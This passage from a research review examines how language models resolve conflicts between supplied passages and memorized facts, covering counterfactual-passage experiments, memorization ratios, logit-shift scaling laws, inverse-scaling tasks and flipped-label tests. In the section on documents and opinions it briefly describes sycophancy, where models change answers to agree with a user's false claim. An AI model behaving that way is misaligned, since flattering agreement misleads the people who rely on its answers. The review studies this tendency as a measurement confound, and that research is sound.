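# Effects of model scale, instruction tuning and reasoning training on whether language models follow supplied text or memory

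## When supplied text contradicts memory, and how the model's choice is measured

A large language model can answer a factual question from what it learned in training or from text supplied in its prompt, and the two sometimes disagree. Longpre, Perisetla and colleagues (2021) tested such conflicts in *Entity-Based Knowledge Conflicts in Question Answering*. In one example, they took a passage saying that the United States declared war on Germany in April 1917, replaced "Germany" with "Taiwan", and asked a question-answering model whom the US fought in World War I. The model answered "Germany", which no longer appeared in the passage, so the answer must have come from training.

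A model's memory, which researchers call *parametric knowledge*, is stored in its parameters, the numerical weights that training adjusts. In practice, it means whatever the model can answer without supplied text. *Supplied text*, or context, means the documents, passages or statements in the prompt. In a *context-memory conflict*, the supplied text supports one answer and the model's memory another. Such conflicts are common in retrieval-augmented generation, where a system looks up documents before it answers. The survey *Conflicts in Texts* (2025) names updated information as one prevalent cause. *Memory vs. Context?* (Fouilhé, Asher and Muller, 2026) gives the example of a model whose training ended before the 2026 World Cup final. Its memory has Argentina as world champion, and only the prompt can supply the fact that Spain won.

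Retrieved documents can also contradict one another, which is a separate problem because the model then has to choose between texts. Liu, Ning and colleagues (2024), in *Open Domain Question Answering with Conflicting Contexts*, found that Google results supported different answers for about 25% of unambiguous factual questions.

A model's size, its instruction and preference tuning, and whether it reasons before answering might all affect whether it follows a passage that contradicts its memory. Each could make the model more or less likely to follow the passage.

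### From base model to reasoning model

Two of these questions concern stages of training. In the first stage, pretraining, the model learns to predict the next token (a word or piece of a word) over trillions of tokens of text, and it acquires most of its factual memory. This produces a *base model*, which continues text but does not reliably carry out requests.

*Instruction tuning*, also called supervised fine-tuning, applies the same next-token objective to pairs of instructions and good responses. *Preference tuning* uses judgements of which response is better. Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), the method used in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022), trains a separate reward model on human preferences, then uses reinforcement learning to adjust the language model so that its responses receive higher rewards. Direct preference optimization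 (DPO), as *OLMo-Detect* (2026) summarises it, trains the language model directly on pairs of chosen and rejected responses, without a reward model.

A *reasoning model* is a model trained, usually by reinforcement learning, to write a long chain of thought before its answer. The reward often comes from a fixed rule, such as checking the final answer to a mathematics problem. In *prompted chain of thought*, by contrast, an ordinary model is prompted to write out steps.

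In real model families, these stages are less separate than their names suggest. *Olmo 3* (Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues, 2025) describes one base model that branches into an Instruct and a Think version, both of which go through supervised fine-tuning, DPO and reinforcement learning. But the developers had already mixed instruction data and thinking traces into the later training of the base. According to *The Hidden Cost of Thinking* (2026), a study of the same family's energy use, the Instruct and Think versions also share a round of supervised training on thinking traces. So comparing Olmo 3 Instruct with its base does not cleanly isolate the effect of instruction tuning, nor does comparing Think with Instruct isolate that of reasoning training. The same caution applies to any family whose developers publish less about their data.

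### The standard experiment

In the usual test, the experimenter first asks the model each question without a passage, records the answers, and keeps only the questions it got right. This last step is called the *known-fact filter*. The experimenter then adds a *counterfactual passage*, which is text altered or written to state something false, and asks each remaining question again. Each new answer is classified as context if it matches the passage, memory if it matches the earlier answer, or other if it matches neither.

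Without the filter, a model that doesn't know the answer can appear to be choosing the text over its memory. Fouilhé and colleagues gave 31 models a one-sentence "passage", such as "The capital of Poland is London", followed by the question. When the false statement concerned the author of a book, the smaller models almost never gave the true author. But the older GPT-2 models and the Pythia models up to 2.8 billion parameters recalled none of the authors even when nothing contradicted them. These models had no memory for the text to contradict, so their answers are not evidence of how a model resolves a conflict.

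Studies differ a good deal in how strictly they check that a model already knows the answer. *Choosing a Side is not Enough* (Luo, Rath and colleagues, 2026) tested five current models, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 5, on advanced questions in psychology, economics and health. It kept a question only if each model answered it correctly at least 80% of the time without a document, which left 86 of the 150 sampled questions. *Task Matters* (Sun, Bai and Dredze, 2025) required the model to answer correctly, take the same position under several phrasings of the question, and reject the opposite position.

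Longpre and colleagues used a looser test, keeping the questions that a model answered correctly when given the original passage. The model could have read "Germany" in that passage without already knowing it, so some of the "Taiwan" answers may not involve a conflict with memory. The memory answers are more reliable evidence, because the substitution removed every mention of the original name.

In *Adaptive Chameleon or Stubborn Sloth*, Xie, Zhang and colleagues (2023) dropped questions to which a model replied that it did not know, but kept wrong answers, reasoning that these are also stored in the weights. To check that answers were stable, they had each model write down the background to its answer, gave that background back to it as a passage, and discarded the question if the answer changed. On PopQA, a set of questions about people, works and places, Llama2-70B changed 2.3% of its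 answers and Vicuna-33B changed 16.6%. An answer that changes this easily is a poor measure of memory. Stability is related to *familiarity*, meaning how strongly a model learned a fact in training, which researchers usually estimate from the popularity of the fact's subject or from the model's confidence. Filtering each model separately also leaves different questions for strong and weak models, which complicates comparisons between sizes.

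Studies also differ in how they make the contradicting passages. Swapping one name for another is easy and precise, but it can damage the text. Human graders picked out the intended answer in 82% of Longpre and colleagues' swapped passages, compared with 91% of the originals. Xie and colleagues instead had ChatGPT write a whole new passage, such as one presenting Néma, a town in Mauritania, as the capital of the Kingdom of France. A second model then checked that the passage supported the false answer.

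Studies also differ in how they classify a model's answers. Longpre and colleagues required an exact match with the memory or context answer. When they examined 40 answers classed as "other", a fifth were memory or context answers in a slightly different form ("the astros" for "the Houston Astros"), and nearly half were inventions found nowhere in the passage. Xie and colleagues avoided the matching problem with multiple choice, offering the memory answer, the passage's answer and "Uncertain". *What LLMs Do in the Shadows* (2026) compares the probabilities the model assigns to the two candidate answers, without having it write one. This also avoids matching errors, but it leaves no "other" category, so its rates are not directly comparable with those from free answers.

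Some studies use another language model to score answers, and that judge can face the same conflict between text and memory. Sun and colleagues report a case in which GPT-4o judged whether an answer about treating a toothache at home agreed with the reference answer. The answer faithfully repeated a passage that recommended putting motor oil on the tooth, but GPT-4o marked it wrong because the advice was dangerous. Over 50 examples, GPT-4o's chance-corrected agreement with a human grader was 0.79, compared with 0.90 between human graders. The choice of judge can also change the size of a result. In *Do LLMs Make More Mistakes If They Do Not Believe the Input* (2026), texts written from counterfactual data scored 0.05 points lower on a five-point scale than texts written from true data when Kimi K3 rated them. The gap was three to four times as large when DeepSeek V4 Pro Preview rated them.

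### Two ways to count the answers

Longpre and colleagues condensed the three groups into a single number, the *memorization ratio*:

M_R = p_o / (p_o + p_s)

Here p_o is the share of answers that match the original, memorized answer, and p_s is the share that match the substitute in the passage. The ratio excludes all other answers, so 0 means that every counted answer came from the text and 1 means that every counted answer came from memory. The *context-following rate* is the share of all conflict cases in which the model gives the supplied text's answer.

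The two can part company. Suppose that two models each face 100 conflicts:

| | Context | Memory | Other | Memorization ratio | Context-following rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 60 | 20 | 20 | 20 / 80 = 0.25 | 60% |
| Model B | 30 | 10 | 60 | 10 / 40 = 0.25 | 30% |

The two models have the same ratio, but model A follows the text at twice the rate of model B. Model B usually gives an answer that neither the text nor its memory supports, and it relies on memory no more than model A does.

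Longpre and colleagues also tested a model that can only copy a stretch of words from the passage. Its memorization ratio was close to zero, as expected, but on a set of news questions 27% of its answers were "other", all on questions it had answered correctly before the substitution. The ratio alone doesn't show this harm. Longpre and colleagues also report that the ratio rises with model size, but that rise doesn't show what happened to the remaining answers.

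Neither number measures whether the model pointed out the contradiction. Luo and colleagues asked for a short justification with each answer and found that only about a third of the responses flagged the conflict. They distinguish silent adoption, where the model gives the document's answer without comment, from flagged adoption, where it notes the conflict but still gives that answer. Both count as context answers, though flagged adoption serves a user much better.

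### Following the text and being right

Experimenters use false passages to tell whether an answer came from the passage or from memory. If the passage had named Germany, the answer "Germany" could have come from either, but "Taiwan" is very unlikely to have come from memory. A high context-following rate is neither good nor bad in itself.

Researchers differ on whether a model succeeds or fails when it follows the supplied text. For Longpre and colleagues, the ideal model gives the substitute answer, since they want systems that can absorb new information. *What LLMs Do in the Shadows* likewise counts the passage's answer as the faithful one. Luo and colleagues consider a user who has unknowingly supplied an erroneous document, and they count it as a failure if the model adopts the document's claim without comment. These judgments are compatible because they suit different tasks. A fact-checker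 is useless if it accepts whatever it reads, but a system that turns a table into prose or reports what a contract contains must reproduce its source even where the source is wrong.

Sun and colleagues made this distinction in their experiment by keeping the facts constant and changing the task. In one version, the model had to answer from its own knowledge and ignore the passage. GPT-5.2 relied too much on the passage, scoring 89.2% when the passage agreed with its memory and 33.7% when the passage plausibly contradicted it. In another version, the model had to use only the passage. Here GPT-5.2 relied on the passage too little, scoring about 31 points lower when the passage implausibly contradicted its memory than when the passage agreed with it.

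The test can also be reversed, so that the supplied text is right and the model's memory is wrong. Kortukov, Rubinstein and colleagues (2024), in *Studying Large Language Model Behaviors Under Context-Memory Conflicts With Real Documents*, collected questions that a model got wrong and supplied genuine documents containing the right answer. For example, a model says that the disease Tesla contracted in 1873 was malaria, and a biographical passage says it was cholera. Across six sets of questions, three open models kept their wrong answer in between 0.1% and 6.2% of cases. These figures do not show that models follow true text more than false text, since the facts also differ, and a model's memory of a wrong answer may be weaker than its memory of a right one. On average, Llama2-7B gave the correct answer 77.0% of the time and kept its old answer 1.6% of the time. The remaining 21.3% of its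 answers fell in the "other" group, matching neither.

Augenstein (2026), in *Understanding the Interplay between LLMs' Utilisation of Parametric and Contextual Knowledge*, compared artificial test sets with evidence retrieved to check real claims. Conflicts with memory were rare in the retrieved evidence, and the artificial sets exaggerated how often models reject a passage. A context-following rate from counterfactual passages is therefore best read as a measure of how models behave when conflicts are created deliberately, and it poorly predicts how often a deployed system will go wrong.

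### Documents and opinions

A user who writes "I'm fairly sure it was Taiwan" also puts a false claim into the prompt. A model that changes its answer to match is agreeing with a person, a tendency known as sycophancy, and may not be treating the claim as evidence. Luo and colleagues distinguish sycophancy from following a document, and contrast their own work, which uses documents, with studies that count how often a model revises its answer after a user objects.

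The distinction also matters for the filter, because a yes-or-no question such as "Is it true that...?" invites agreement, and a model may appear to hold whichever position the experimenter states. Sun and colleagues therefore required models to answer consistently across several phrasings and to reject the alternative, though they concede that this reduces the problem without removing it. They also cite earlier findings that sycophancy grows with model size and with instruction tuning. If an experiment words its false claim as the user's own view, larger or tuned models could therefore seem to follow the context more often because they are more ready to agree with the user.

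## The case that larger models rely more on memory

In the simplest account of a context-memory conflict, the model scores the answer from memory and the answer from the supplied text, then gives the one with the higher score. The memory answer starts ahead because of training, so the context answer wins only if the supplied text raises its score enough. Larger models memorize more facts and, on this account, memorize each one more strongly, which gives the memory answer a bigger lead. A larger model should therefore follow the same contradicting sentence less often. McKenzie, Lyzhov and colleagues (2023), in *Inverse Scaling*, call this a strong prior, meaning that larger models rely more on what they learned in pretraining and less on the prompt.

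There is good evidence that larger models memorize more. *Memorization Dynamics of Fill-in-the-Middle Pretraining* (2026) trained Llama 3.2 models of 1 billion and 3 billion parameters under the same conditions, and the larger one reproduced more of its training text. *Inferring the Size of Large Language Models From Popular Text Memorization* (2026) proposes estimating a model's size from how accurately it continues famous texts. But reciting a text is different from keeping to a fact when the prompt contradicts it. For larger models to rely more on memory, the memory answer's lead must also grow faster with size than the effect of the supplied text, which needs to be tested with prompts that contradict what the model has memorized.

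### Fine-tuned question-answering models

Longpre and colleagues tested Google's text-to-text model T5 at 60 million, 770 million, 3 billion and 11 billion parameters. They fine-tuned each size on Natural Questions, a collection of real search queries, pairing each question with the passage that a retriever ranked highest. They then tested the models on correct passages with a false answer swapped in, as in the "Taiwan" example.

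The memorization ratio rose with model size on every test set. On the training questions, and on new questions whose answers also occurred in the training data, the ratio rose from below 0.15 for the smallest model to at least 0.50 for the largest, with no sign of levelling off. On questions whose answers never occurred in the training data, the ratio was much lower, and the rise appeared in the largest models.

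That gap between the test sets suggests much of the "memory" came from fine-tuning. *Rich Knowledge Sources Bring Complex Knowledge Conflicts* (Chen, Zhang and Choi, 2022) reached the same conclusion about a similar model. So the steep part of the trend mainly shows that larger models memorize their fine-tuning answers better. It is weaker evidence about facts from pretraining, which are what matter when someone prompts a general-purpose model.

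Another objection is that the models may simply have learned during training that passages are unreliable. According to Chen and colleagues, a single retrieved passage contained the right answer only about half the time. In the other half of cases, a model could reduce its training error only by recalling the answer and ignoring the passage.

Longpre and colleagues' experiments support this. The memorization ratio rose when they trained on lower-ranked, less relevant passages, and fell to a minimum when the training passages always contained the answer. When they added passages with swapped answers, which increased the training data by about a quarter, the ratio on training questions fell from 0.295 to 0.026. Accuracy on unaltered questions with unseen answers rose from 32.9% to 40.0%, so the model had also become better at reading.

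Chen and colleagues repeated the substitution test with Fusion-in-Decoder, a system built on T5-large that reads many passages at once. They replaced the answer in every passage that mentioned it. The table shows their results on Natural Questions with the same number of passages in training and testing.

| Passages per question | Questions with the answer in at least one passage | Memorization ratio |
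|---|---|---|
| 1 | 48.5% | 0.141 |
| 5 | 72.9% | 0.048 |
| 20 | 83.1% | 0.020 |
| 50 | 86.8% | 0.021 |
| 100 | 88.7% | 0.036 |

The ratio depended on whether the answer had usually been available during training, not on the number of passages at test time. A model trained with 100 passages but tested with one had a ratio of only 0.015. The comparison is a little rough because Chen and colleagues filtered the questions separately for each model, so each result covers a different set. On TriviaQA, a set of trivia questions, the ratio fell from 0.348 with one passage to 0.085 with 100.

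Memory still influenced the model's answers when the passages disagreed. Chen and colleagues replaced the answer in a random half of the passages that contained it, so the original and the substitute had roughly equal support. On Natural Questions, the model gave the original answer 52% of the time and the substitute 25%. On TriviaQA, the figures were 59% and 15%. They concluded that the model relied on memory to choose between the two, although its preference for the original was weaker when the substitute was more realistic.

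Imperfect retrieval explains why the memorization ratio was high, but it doesn't fully explain why the ratio rose with size. All four of Longpre and colleagues' T5 models trained on imperfect passages, yet the largest relied on memory far more than the smallest, plausibly because a larger model can recall more of the missing answers and so gains more from ignoring an unhelpful passage. If so, the trend depends on both size and poor retrieval, and might disappear in large models trained on reliable passages. Chen and colleagues' experiments cannot settle this, because their main model came in only one size. They did not expect memorization to stay rare in models with much richer memory, such as GPT-3 and PaLM, but did not test any.

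### Scaling laws in base models

*Better and Worse with Scale* (Kukreja, Sah and colleagues, 2026) avoided the retrieval problem by using base models, which have had no fine-tuning on passages. It tested seven Cerebras-GPT models (111 million to 13 billion parameters) and then six Pythia models (410 million to 12 billion). The questions were unfinished factual statements, such as "The capital of Germany is", and covered 47 kinds of relation. Each was preceded by a short context containing a wrong answer, or distractor.

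They measured how much the context changed the model's *logit* for a token. A logit is the raw score that a model gives to each possible next token before it converts the scores into probabilities. For a token t, the shift is

Δ_t = logit(t | context) − logit(t | no context)

If the sentence "The capital of Germany is Munich" raises the logit of "Munich" from 4 to 10, the shift is 6. Kukreja and colleagues then fitted a power law to the distractor's shift across model sizes:

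E(N) = a · N^b

Here E is the shift, N is the number of parameters, and a and b are constants. Taking logarithms gives log E = log a + b log N, so b is the slope of a straight line on a log-log plot. A negative b means that the shift shrinks as models grow. The results for Cerebras-GPT were:

| Context before "The capital of Germany is" | Distractor's shift, 111M | Distractor's shift, 13B | b |
|---|---|---|---|
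| Counterfactual: "The capital of Germany is Munich." | 9.69 | 2.30 | −0.33 |
| Related: "The capital of France is Paris." | 7.06 | 3.90 | −0.14 |
| Irrelevant: "Dolphins are mammals." | 3.02 | 4.61 | +0.09 |
| Random: "Telescope." | 0.82 | 1.97 | +0.22 |

According to these fits, a model ten times larger has about 0.47 times the shift for a counterfactual token and 1.65 times the shift for a random one. The fits are close (R² is 0.93 for counterfactual contexts and 0.91 for random ones), although each uses only seven models. In Pythia, the counterfactual shift also fell, from 4.85 to 2.06 (b = −0.26), and the random shift also rose, from 1.68 to 2.78 (b = +0.16).

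Kukreja and colleagues explain the split by two tendencies that strengthen with model size. One is copying, which raises the score of any token that has just appeared. The other is a filter that suppresses meaningful text when it conflicts with stored knowledge. A lone word like "Telescope" cannot conflict with stored knowledge, so only copying affects its score. They inferred this from the scores and did not examine the models' internal workings. The growth in copying fits experiments in which larger models more readily learn deliberately flipped labels from examples in the prompt.

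### What a logit shift says about the answer

Kukreja and colleagues describe the largest model as about four times more resistant to counterfactual misinformation than the smallest. That figure is the ratio of the two shifts, 9.69 to 2.30, so it doesn't mean the largest model gives a quarter as many false answers.

Which of two tokens is more probable depends on the gap between their logits:

p(true) / p(false) = exp(logit(true) − logit(false))

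Adding the same amount to both logits leaves this ratio unchanged. The counterfactual sentences in fact raised the true token's logit as well, by 3.20 in the smallest model and 1.23 in the largest. To see which answer is ahead, one has to start with the true token's lead when there is no context and add the change that the context makes to that lead. Kukreja and colleagues' averages for the counterfactual condition in Cerebras-GPT give this breakdown:

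| Model size | True token's lead without context | Change caused by the false sentence | Lead with the false sentence |
|---|---|---|---|
| 111M | 0.97 | −6.50 | −5.53 |
| 256M | 1.19 | −4.57 | −3.38 |
| 590M | 0.98 | −3.32 | −2.35 |
| 1.3B | 0.83 | −1.11 | −0.27 |
| 2.7B | 0.72 | −1.67 | −0.95 |
| 6.7B | 1.12 | −1.23 | −0.11 |
| 13B | 2.10 | −1.07 | +1.03 |

At 111 million parameters, the false token is ahead by 5.53, which corresponds to odds of about 250 to 1. The true token is ahead on average only in the 13-billion-parameter model, at odds of nearly 3 to 1.

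The breakdown only partly supports the idea that memory becomes harder to overcome. Up to 1.3 billion parameters, the true token's initial lead hardly changes, while the effect of the false sentence shrinks to about a sixth of its original size. From 1.3 billion to 13 billion, the effect of the sentence is roughly constant, and the true token ends up ahead because its initial lead is bigger in the largest model. This second result fits the argument well, but it depends on a single model.

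It also makes the power law unreliable for models much larger than 13 billion parameters. The false token's own shift falls mostly by 2.7 billion parameters, where it is 2.46. At 13 billion it is still 2.30. In Pythia, however, the false sentence changes the lead less and less up to the largest model.

About a third of the shift's fall from 9.69 to 2.30 comes from a higher starting point. Without any context, the false token's average logit, from which the shift is measured, rises from 3.65 in the smallest Cerebras-GPT model to 6.19 in the largest, perhaps because larger models know that Munich is at least a plausible answer. Kukreja and colleagues report no consistent trend in the distractors' starting scores, but their figures for the counterfactual questions rise at every step up to 6.7 billion parameters.

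Larger models raise the score of a random word such as "Telescope" by more than small models do, but they are even less likely to choose it over the true token, "Berlin". The shift more than doubles with model size, yet the true token scores higher in every model, and its lead with the random word present grows from 5.54 to 8.24.

These figures are averages over many questions, so they don't show how often a model follows the context. A model could have the true token ahead of the false one on average and still give the false answer on a large share of questions, and a third token could rank above both. Kukreja and colleagues also don't mention limiting the questions to facts the models already knew. If the small models didn't know some of the answers, as with the book authors in Fouilhé and colleagues' test, part of the trend reflects facts they never learned.

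Factors other than size also matter. With a false sentence in the prompt, even the smallest Pythia model, at 410 million parameters, assigns the true token a higher logit on average than the false one, whereas no Cerebras-GPT model below 13 billion parameters does. The published Pythia figures are not fully consistent, because the reported gaps differ from the differences between the reported logits, but both sets of figures put the true token ahead at every size.

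### Capitals, Olympic medals and code

Bae, Churchwell and colleagues (2025), in *That's Deprecated!*, looked at the answers that models write. They gave Llama 3 models of 1 billion, 3 billion and 8 billion parameters false statements about national capitals and Olympic gold medallists, each followed by the matching question. They treated the answer a model gave without the statement as its memory, whether or not that answer was correct.

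They also extended the test to programming. After a model wrote a Python solution to a problem, they told it that a function or operator in its solution had been deprecated and removed, and asked it to solve the problem again. The new solution counted as following the context if it avoided the removed item. In another version, they supplied a replacement function that the model had to use instead.

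| Share of responses that followed the context | 1B | 3B | 8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| World capitals | 47.7% | 7.6% | 0.5% |
| Olympic gold medallists | 100% | 95.2% | 76.7% |
| Code, function removed | 5.1% | 15.6% | 17.4% |
| Code, operator removed | 5.3% | 8.1% | 10.6% |
| Code, function replaced | 1.9% | 9.4% | 25.7% |

Bae and colleagues conclude that models rely more on memory when they are larger and when the task is easier. The results for capitals show this clearly, as the largest model almost never accepted a false capital. In the code tasks, however, the larger models followed the context more often, although all three models still mostly kept using the removed item.

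The difference may arise because a model can accept a false capital by copying a name, but to do without a Python function it has to find another way to solve the problem, which a small model may not be able to do. When told that a function was gone, the 1-billion-parameter model produced a working solution without it in 1.3% of cases, compared with 14.1% for the 8-billion-parameter model. A small model's failure to follow the context can therefore reflect a lack of skill as well as reliance on memory.

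The Olympic results are weaker evidence than they first appear. The 8-billion-parameter model followed the false statement 23 percentage points less often than the 1-billion-parameter model, but it returned to its earlier answer in only 9.3% of cases and gave a third answer in another 14.0%. The difference between the Olympic and capitals results probably reflects how common each kind of fact is in training data, so familiarity might explain some of the apparent effect of size.

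The capitals result also depends on the wording. Most of the difference between the two sizes disappeared when the false statement said that a city "is now" or "has just become" the capital. The 1-billion model followed those statements 4.3% of the time, compared with 2.4% for the 8-billion model. The sample is also small, since Bae and colleagues produced the 870 responses for each condition by pairing 30 questions with 29 false answers each.

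### Memorized phrases

McKenzie and colleagues ran the Inverse Scaling Prize, a public contest to find tasks on which larger models do worse. In Memo Trap, one of the winning tasks, the model is told to write a quotation that ends in an unusual word. For example, it must end a quote that begins "Absence makes the heart grow" with "heavy". The test compares the probabilities the model gives to "heavy" and to the familiar ending, "fonder", so random guessing would score 50%. Human checkers agreed with the intended answer every time.

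In most of the model families, performance fell steadily as size increased. McKenzie and colleagues measured size by training compute, which reflects both parameters and data. In Redefine, another winning task, the model is told, for instance, to treat π as 462 and then asked for the first digit of π. Performance on this task showed a similar but noisier decline, and in every family the largest model did worse than the smallest.

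These tasks isolate the conflict between the prompt and a strong memory. Unlike the usual test, a Memo Trap prompt gives an instruction rather than a factual claim that a model could have reason to doubt, and a model that writes "fonder" has failed to follow the instruction. Memo Trap is therefore good evidence that memorized word sequences become harder to override as models get larger, but only indirect evidence about whether larger models reject false passages.

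Wei, Kim and colleagues (2022), in *Inverse scaling can become U-shaped*, checked whether the decline continues in larger models. They tested Google's PaLM models, the largest of which used about five times as much training compute as any model in the original contest. The percentages of correct answers were:

| Task and prompt | 1B | 8B | 62B | 540B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Memo Trap, no example | 54.6 | 33.5 | 31.0 | 40.2 |
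| Memo Trap, one solved example | 55.9 | 38.3 | 44.1 | 57.8 |
| Redefine, no example | 71.5 | 64.7 | 56.7 | 44.1 |
| Redefine, one solved example | 64.8 | 68.2 | 67.1 | 69.1 |

On Memo Trap, accuracy fell and then partly recovered as models grew, but the largest model was still below chance. Wei and colleagues suggest that small models can neither recite the quote nor follow the instruction, medium-sized models can recite it, and only very large ones can set the quote aside and follow the instruction. They call this explanation speculative and did not test it. The smallest model also trained on far less text than the others (40 billion tokens instead of 780 billion), so parameter count alone does not explain the first drop.

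Performance on Redefine kept getting worse with size, but a single solved example removed the decline. On Memo Trap, an example raised the largest model above chance. The larger models could evidently override the memorized answer once the prompt made the task clearer, so part of the original trend came from how they interpreted the prompt.

Not every later model recovered as PaLM did. McKenzie and colleagues report that GPT-4 scored below chance on Memo Trap and below all the GPT-3 models. The survey *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) still explains inverse scaling by saying that larger, more confident models choose the more probable wrong answer, but it cites work from 2023 and adds no newer results. It therefore remains unclear whether the trend holds in the models of 2025 and 2026.

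## The case that larger models are better at following supplied text

PaLM's partial recovery on Memo Trap fits an opposing view that following a prompt against memory is a skill that improves with size. The model has to work out what the prompt requires and hold back the answer it would otherwise give. A larger model has a stronger memory to override, but on this view its skill grows faster than its memory. It should therefore follow the supplied text more often than a smaller model once the prompt makes clear that the text takes priority.

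### Flipped labels

The view comes largely from Jerry Wei, Jason Wei and colleagues (2023), in *Larger Language Models Do In-Context Learning Differently*. They gave models a list of labelled examples followed by a new item to label, and they swapped the labels in the examples. One of their tasks uses phrases from film reviews:

| Text in the prompt | Correct label | Label shown |
|---|---|---|
| "trashy time" | Negative | Positive |
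| "with purpose and finesse" | Positive | Negative |
| "sentimental cliches" | Negative | Positive |
| "the sheer joy and pride" | Positive | Negative |
| "one of the more intelligent children's movies to hit theaters this year" | Positive | (left for the model) |

The full prompt has 32 examples, 16 of each kind. A model that follows them labels the last phrase negative, while one that relies on the ordinary meaning of the words labels it positive. Jerry Wei and colleagues scored answers against the correct labels, so on a two-label task a score well below 50% means the model followed the flipped examples. A model that scores 90% with correct examples would score 10% if it flipped every answer.

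They ran the test on up to six two-label tasks, with 100 items per task. The models were GPT-3 (about 350 million to 175 billion parameters), OpenAI's InstructGPT and Codex families, whose sizes are not public, and PaLM at 8, 62 and 540 billion parameters. They also tested Flan-PaLM, an instruction-tuned version of PaLM.

Even when every label was flipped, small models' scores fell only slightly and often stayed at or above 50%. The score of text-davinci-002, an InstructGPT model, fell from 90.3% to 22.5%, about 84% of the drop to 9.7% that a perfect flip would have produced. PaLM's score went as low as 31%. Jerry Wei and colleagues concluded that the ability to override the meaning of a label emerges only in large models.

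GPT-3 doesn't fit this conclusion well. Its 175-billion-parameter version is nearly three times the size of the middle PaLM model, yet it never scored clearly below chance. Jerry Wei and colleagues classed every GPT-3 model as "small" because they all behaved alike, which makes the claim about size partly circular. The largest GPT-3 model also scored no better than chance on two tasks with correct labels, so it had no ability on those tasks that flipped labels could reverse. The PaLM models offer the cleanest comparison because they share the same training data and differ only in size, but there are only three of them. The effect of size also depends on the task. When models had to separate subjective from objective sentences, those of every size moved towards the flipped labels.

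### Labels without a meaning

A model could fail the flipped test because it can't learn a rule from examples, or because it can't apply a learned rule that contradicts the labels' usual meaning. To separate these causes, Jerry Wei and colleagues replaced the labels with unrelated words, such as "foo" for negative and "bar" for positive. A model can then succeed only by learning from the examples, and the correct answer doesn't conflict with anything in its memory.

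Small models lost much more accuracy than large ones when the labels changed to "foo" and "bar", and larger models gained more from extra examples. On RTE, which tests whether one sentence follows from another, PaLM scored near chance at 8 and 62 billion parameters but well above it at 540 billion. So part of what improves with size is the ability to learn a rule from a prompt.

The comparison between the two tests is more relevant to conflicts with memory. Models nearly always did better with "foo" and "bar" than with flipped labels, and the gap was widest in medium-sized models. It reached 74 percentage points for text-curie-001 on the film reviews. That model could learn the rule when the labels meant nothing, but largely failed to apply it when it contradicted what the labels mean. The largest models could usually do both. This is the best evidence in the study that overriding memory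 is a separate skill from learning in general.

### The effect of instruction tuning

Instruction tuning changed the two results in opposite directions. With "foo" and "bar" as labels, Flan-PaLM scored higher than PaLM on average, with a gain of 9.6 points at 8 billion parameters. With flipped labels, Flan-PaLM followed the labels' ordinary meanings more than PaLM did at every size and on every task. Even its 540-billion-parameter version never scored clearly below chance. Jerry Wei and colleagues conclude that instruction tuning improves learning from examples but strengthens reliance on the meaning of labels even more.

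One plausible reason is that Flan-PaLM's tuning data used natural labels, so a model that relied on the usual meaning of "positive" would have done well in training. Symbol tuning, a later method, fine-tunes models on arbitrary labels instead. The result doesn't extend to all instruction tuning, since text-davinci-002 is also instruction-tuned and flipped its answers more completely than any PaLM model. Jerry Wei and colleagues did not compare InstructGPT with GPT-3 directly, because they couldn't establish that tuning was the only difference between the two models.

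### Flipped labels in newer models

Later experiments undermine the idea that only very large models can follow flipped labels. In *Semantic Anchors in In-Context Learning*, Krishna Kumar (2025) concludes that models of 1 to 12 billion parameters cannot override the meaning of a label, but his result does not show this. He tested eight open models with up to eight flipped examples and reports a "semantic override rate" of exactly zero for each. That rate counts answers that match both the correct label and the flipped label. Because the two always differ, even a model that flipped every answer would score zero.

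The accuracy figures are more informative. These are the scores after eight examples, and as before, a score below 50% means that the model mostly followed the flipped labels:

| Model | Short film reviews, correct examples | Short film reviews, flipped | Long film reviews, flipped | Hate speech, flipped |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 1B, tuned | 84.2% | 66.9% | 59.2% | 35.9% |
| Gemma 3 4B, tuned | 90.7% | 81.6% | 81.1% | 57.3% |
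| Gemma 3 12B, tuned | 93.1% | 63.0% | 57.4% | 43.1% |
| Llama 3.2 3B, tuned | 90.7% | 55.8% | 52.0% | 59.4% |
| Llama 3.1 8B, tuned | 92.5% | 47.4% | 48.4% | 53.7% |
| Llama 3.1 8B, base | 91.9% | 37.4% | 41.1% | 34.6% |

The base Llama model mostly followed the flipped labels on all three tasks, though it has far fewer parameters (8 billion) than the GPT-3 model that never flipped. Of the three Gemma models, the 4-billion-parameter one resisted the flipped labels most and the other two were fairly close together, so there is no steady trend with size. Like Flan-PaLM, the tuned Llama 8B model kept to the ordinary meaning more than its base did, in its case on all three tasks.

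Eight examples are also a weaker test than 32. On the short reviews, the base Llama model scored 66.4% after four flipped examples and 37.4% after eight, so its score could well have fallen further with more. *Belief Dynamics Reveal the Dual Nature of In-Context Learning and Activation Steering* (2025) likewise reports that a model needed many more examples to flip labels than to adopt a persona.

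Even smaller models can learn flipped labels on some tasks. *Understanding In-Context Learning Beyond Transformers* (2025) tested several architectures, including models of 1.2 to 1.4 billion parameters, on tasks that depend on understanding a given text. Every model improved with more flipped examples.

Gao and Gao (2026), in *A Circuit for In-Context Learning*, traced how models use attention heads, the components that move information between positions in the prompt, to learn such labels. In three base models of 3 to 4 billion parameters, about twenty heads record at each label what kind of sentence came before it. About ninety later heads compare the new sentence with these records and copy the matching label. Another two dozen or so, which they call brakes, suppress the most recent label.

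When the labels are meaningful words, the same types of head carry the part of the answer that follows the examples, while other parts of the model carry the influence of word meaning. Gao and Gao compared four sizes of Qwen3, from 0.6 to 8 billion parameters. The models that suppressed the influence of word meaning more strongly also had a larger margin on flipped labels. This is a correlation across four models from one family, but it suggests that a model can learn to suppress a strong memory without that memory getting weaker.

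The evidence from newer models therefore supports the existence of the skill, but it doesn't establish a size threshold or a steady improvement with size. Results also vary with the number of examples, the task and the tuning.

### Training models to follow passages

Labels are very different from the passages used in the standard experiment. Li, Rawat and colleagues (2022) tested passages directly in *Large Language Models with Controllable Working Memory*, using the two largest T5 models and all three sizes of PaLM. They kept only questions that all five models answered correctly from memory, so every size was tested on the same conflicts. They counted an answer as following the passage if it contained more than 80% of the words in the passage's false answer, excluding common words.

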